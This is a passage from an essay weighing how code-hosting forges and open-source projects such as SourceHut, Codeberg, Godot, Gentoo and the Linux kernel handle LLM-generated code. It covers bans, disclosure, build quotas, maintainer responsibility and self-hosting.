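The main reason for the ban is the climate. According to SourceHut, planned AI infrastructure will need about as much electricity as India, and will either take clean power from other uses or increase the burning of fossil fuels. SourceHut also objects to how AI companies took free software for training, how they treat the workers who prepare their data, and how governments use AI for surveillance and deportation. It concedes that LLMs find real bugs and that many programmers get good results from them.

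These reasons don't fit the exceptions very well. An LLM that spends an hour looking for security holes may use more electricity than one that writes a short function, but SourceHut allows the first and forbids the second. The ban also saves electricity only if developers stop using LLMs, and SourceHut suggests that those who won't might prefer GitHub. A small forge can more easily achieve SourceHut's other stated aim, which is to give people who share these concerns a place to work together.

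SourceHut doesn't seem to have published any results. In mid-November, its front page still featured the August announcement. At least one long-time supporter, Hårek, has left. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek describes using LLMs for routine coding work, proofreading and planning migrations. The new terms allow some of this, but Hårek didn't want to "second-guess where the line is" with every upload.

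That counts against Ronacher's view that a total ban would at least be clear. Suppose a developer asks an LLM why a function is slow, reads the corrected version it suggests, and types out something similar. SourceHut allows private questions but not help with writing code, and this case involves some of each. Codeberg's clause wouldn't affect someone who does this occasionally. With a total ban, developers don't have to calculate percentages, but many more of them are close to the limit of what is allowed.

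### Declarations and quotas

マリウス proposed treating AI-written projects as a cost problem. Authors would tick a box to declare that a repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg would then move it to separate servers with fewer resources and specific quotas, and might charge the author for the resources it used. Visitors would see a notice that Codeberg takes no responsibility for the code and, possibly, that it disapproves of LLMs. Codeberg would permanently ban anyone caught hiding their use of AI. マリウス would treat cryptocurrency projects the same way.

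This plan would let every project stay and would charge the people who use the most resources. But it depends on authors answering honestly even though they would be treated worse for it. マリウス admits that honesty would be free only "at first". After that, a developer whose builds cost €5 a month would pay €60 a year and have a warning put on the project, but could avoid both by lying and not getting caught. Detection is so unreliable that anyone who took a little care probably wouldn't be.

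The box would also affect people whom the clause doesn't. It covers repositories with *any* LLM-generated code, so a maintainer who accepted one AI-written patch into a large hand-written program would have to declare it and accept the lower tier. If they didn't know that an LLM had written the patch, they could be accused of lying. マリウス could fix this by asking about "most" of the code, but that would bring back the problem of measuring how much of it an LLM wrote.

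Outlook Respawn's *Godot draws clear line on AI assisted contributions* (2026) reported in June that pull requests with disclosed AI use made up only 1.27 per cent of those the game engine Godot had merged in recent release cycles. This figure can't show whether contributors were honest, because it could be low if few of them used AI, if reviewers rejected most of those patches, or if many people didn't disclose their AI use.

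Godot also runs a store where people share add-ons for the engine. According to a user in *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, its upload form has a field for disclosing AI use and encourages people to fill it in. The store is a closer parallel to Codeberg than the engine is, because it distributes other people's work. Authors have less reason to lie about using AI if disclosing it carries no penalty, though some would still fear harassment. A label could help visitors who want to know how a program was made, but it wouldn't help Codeberg pay for storage.

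Codeberg could deal with the bill separately by applying quotas to everyone, which is close to what Ronacher suggested. It already has storage quotas and could also limit build time, for example to 200 minutes a month per project, plus 100 for every active contributor. A lone developer would get 300 minutes and a team of twenty would get 2,200. If a lone developer's agent triggered 250 two-minute builds in one evening, the quota would run out after 150 builds at most.

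A quota like this would address Codeberg's complaint about people who use resources as if they had a team. It would also restrict a lone developer who writes an operating system by hand and needs long builds to test it. Codeberg would have to consider requests for more build time and watch for people inventing contributors to get it, but that is still easier than establishing who wrote 22,000 lines of code.

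Supporters of the clause can answer that resource use was only part of the problem. Quotas would do nothing about copyright or crawlers, and small AI-written projects could still fill the site's search results. Codeberg already expects to tolerate most small experiments and scripts, though, which weakens the last objection. Charging for extra use would also burden a small association with billing and disputes. SourceHut's experience is little evidence of whether charges would work, because its paying users choose a price they can afford instead of paying for what they use.

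### Letting each project decide

A project can ban AI-written code without its host's help. Gentoo did so in April 2024, nearly two years before it began accepting contributions through Codeberg. Górny (2024) announced that Gentoo's council had unanimously banned contributions made "with the assistance of" AI language tools. The council can reconsider if a tool appears that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns. heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* quotes Górny as saying that LLMs are "really good at producing plausible-looking nonsense". He accepted that they can help people who know what they are doing, but he didn't trust that every contributor does.

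The catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans in November 2026, most of them on GitHub. Their rules vary a lot. The PDF tool pdfcpu refuses contributions that AI tools "created substantially", while stb, a collection of small C libraries, won't accept a bug report that somebody has analysed with AI. The list also includes a collection of add-ons for Claude, whose maintainers banned AI-assisted pull requests because they were getting too many. They obviously don't object to AI as such, but they needed to protect their time, and a rule for their own project was enough to do that.

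Limited reviewer time was also the main reason for Godot's new policy. Godot (2026) explains that AI has made pull requests easier to produce, while the number of people who can review them has stayed the same. Volunteers put up with the tedium of reviewing partly because they are teaching a newcomer who may later become a maintainer, and they lose that reward if their feedback goes to a machine.

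Godot's policy requires contributors to write their own code and disclose any AI help with it. They may use AI only for menial jobs such as completing a line. Using autonomous agents or vibe-coding leads to an automatic ban. Contributors may not use AI to write messages to maintainers, though they may use machine translation on their own words. Godot also requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before submitting a new feature or a major reorganisation of the code.

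The limit on newcomers may prove the most useful part, because maintainers can apply it by counting merged pull requests, without having to detect AI. But capable newcomers who wrote a good feature by hand now have to fix a few bugs first. Several users in the Godot forum were happy with the policy, and some wanted similar rules for the add-on store. One said critics elsewhere had demanded a complete ban, but this user thought nobody could enforce it.

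The Linux kernel allows AI-assisted contributions. In a 2025 debate reported by the news site LWN, the kernel developer Kees Cook called a ban "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Later that year, maintainers agreed that a person must answer for every patch, contributors should disclose their tools, and purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes how this became written policy with Linux 7.0.

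The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a person to sign off a patch, to certify their right to submit it. That person must review all the AI-written code and take full responsibility for it. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, from the same documentation, adds that contributors must be able to defend everything they submit. If a few prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. A maintainer may treat the patch like any other, ask the contributor to explain it in more detail, or reject it, so two maintainers could treat the same patch differently.

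Linus Torvalds defended this approach on a kernel mailing list in July 2026. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that Linux is "not one of those anti-AI projects" and that nobody could still doubt that AI is useful. People who disagreed could "do the open-source thing and fork it", or walk away. He had also complained in May that AI-generated reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (PC Gamer, *The continued flood of AI reports has basically made the security list*). He was objecting to people who find a bug with AI and then do nothing more about it.

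Drew DeVault, who founded SourceHut, replied a week later in *AI in Linux* (2026). He argues that telling critics to fork the kernel is disingenuous because nobody could realistically maintain a separate version of the world's largest software project. He also rejects Torvalds's claim that the kernel is about technology and not politics, because its copyleft licence is itself a way to influence how companies behave. Developers who dislike AI can no longer avoid it, either. Sashiko, a new tool, uses an LLM to review patches, and DeVault sees a growing expectation that contributors will respond to its comments.

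This last point is a drawback of the Linux approach for people who chose not to use AI. The invitation to fork is also easier to accept for a small program than for Linux. But Torvalds can reasonably judge patches by their quality, because Linux has maintainers who read them. Codeberg has nobody who reads each new project, so it can't adopt the whole system.

Codeberg could adopt the requirement that a person take responsibility for the code. Each project's owner would promise that they understand the code and will maintain it, and a moderator who received a complaint could ask them to explain part of it. An owner who used AI carefully would pass, while one who had never looked at the code would probably fail. Moderators wouldn't need to know who wrote the code, but they would need enough technical knowledge to judge the explanation, and a few of these conversations could take a volunteer's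 whole evening.

Disclosure in Linux has limits too. DeVault counted just over 1,200 commits since September 2025 with an "Assisted-by" tag, most of which indicate help from an LLM, but nobody knows how many more should have one. The tag used to name the model. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants* because naming models gave proprietary companies free advertising. That seems fair, but the shorter tag makes related patches harder to find if one model turns out to have copied somebody's code.

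A project's own rules against AI-written contributions protect its reviewers much better than they protect its host. Gentoo can reject an AI-written patch, but it cannot block a stranger's AI-written project on the same servers. Even if Codeberg left every other decision to its projects, it would still need some limit on resource use.

### Running a forge of one's own

Developers who don't want to depend on another forge's rules can run Forgejo themselves. Renting a server is cheap, but they have to install updates, make backups and fix whatever breaks.

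Marijn Haverbeke maintains CodeMirror, a text editor that other developers build into websites. He moved it from GitHub to his own Forgejo server because he disliked depending on a company that could ban his account or change its terms "on a whim". In the discussion of the migration, a user asked whether a large platform would be more reliable than one person's machine. Haverbeke didn't promise constant service, but he said an outage of a few hours would hardly affect anyone, since developers keep their own copies of the code and install the finished package from elsewhere. At worst, he said, somebody would have to report a bug a day later.

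He kept the issue numbers, left the old pages on GitHub with links to the new ones, and let people log in with a GitHub or Codeberg account. Users still had to resubscribe to any issues they were following, and he needed a new way to run his tests. The project already depended on him as its only maintainer, and it now depends on his server too.

CodeMirror had users who were willing to follow it, but a new program has none, and nobody browsing other projects will come across it on a private server. Letting people log in with an existing account removes the obstacle that Maganti described in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, though they still have to find the project.

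The work also grows quickly if the owner lets strangers register. IanKelling (2026), commenting on LWN, recalled looking in 2020 for a public forge that ran free software without being closely involved in developing it, and finding none. He had wanted to know, among other things, whether anyone could run such a site without writing a lot of anti-spam code. Public forges also have to support users and defend against attacks. *What's cooking on SourceHut?* (DeVault and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a quarter in which DeVault spent most of his time on a grant proposal and the rest on jobs such as code reviews, user support, small fixes and fending off floods of traffic meant to knock the site offline.

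A developer who moves an AI-built project from Codeberg to a private forge may still end up spending evenings defending it against AI companies' crawlers. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) reported that crawlers caused dozens of short outages a week at SourceHut, and that friends who ran their own servers had the same trouble.

### A solo developer who reads the code

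Ronacher wanted Codeberg either to refuse all LLM involvement or to write rules about spam and resources. SourceHut refused all LLM involvement, and quotas for everyone would cover most of the second option. マリウス's plan falls between the two because it limits resources but still depends on where the code came from.

The choice matters a great deal to a developer who works alone and has an agent write most of a recipe manager, but reads and corrects every function before publishing it. This developer breaks Codeberg's clause, although Codeberg will probably tolerate the program while it stays small.

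| Rule | Could they host the program? | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| SourceHut's ban | No | They would have to write it by hand or go elsewhere |
| Declaration with quotas | Yes, with a warning label | Possible fees, and visitors who avoid anything with the label |
| The same quotas for everyone | Yes | Fewer automatic builds, if they use a lot |
| A promise to understand and maintain the code | Yes | Time spent answering questions if somebody complains |
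| Rules set by each project | Yes | Godot and Gentoo would refuse similar code as a contribution, while Linux might accept it |
| Their own forge | Yes | Upkeep, and fewer chances of being found |

Equal quotas would suit this developer best, because they could plan around a published number of minutes and wouldn't have to prove anything about how they work. But somebody who had never read their own program's code would get the same quota. Only the promise to understand and maintain the code would distinguish the two developers, and Codeberg would need people with the time and knowledge to check whether they kept it.
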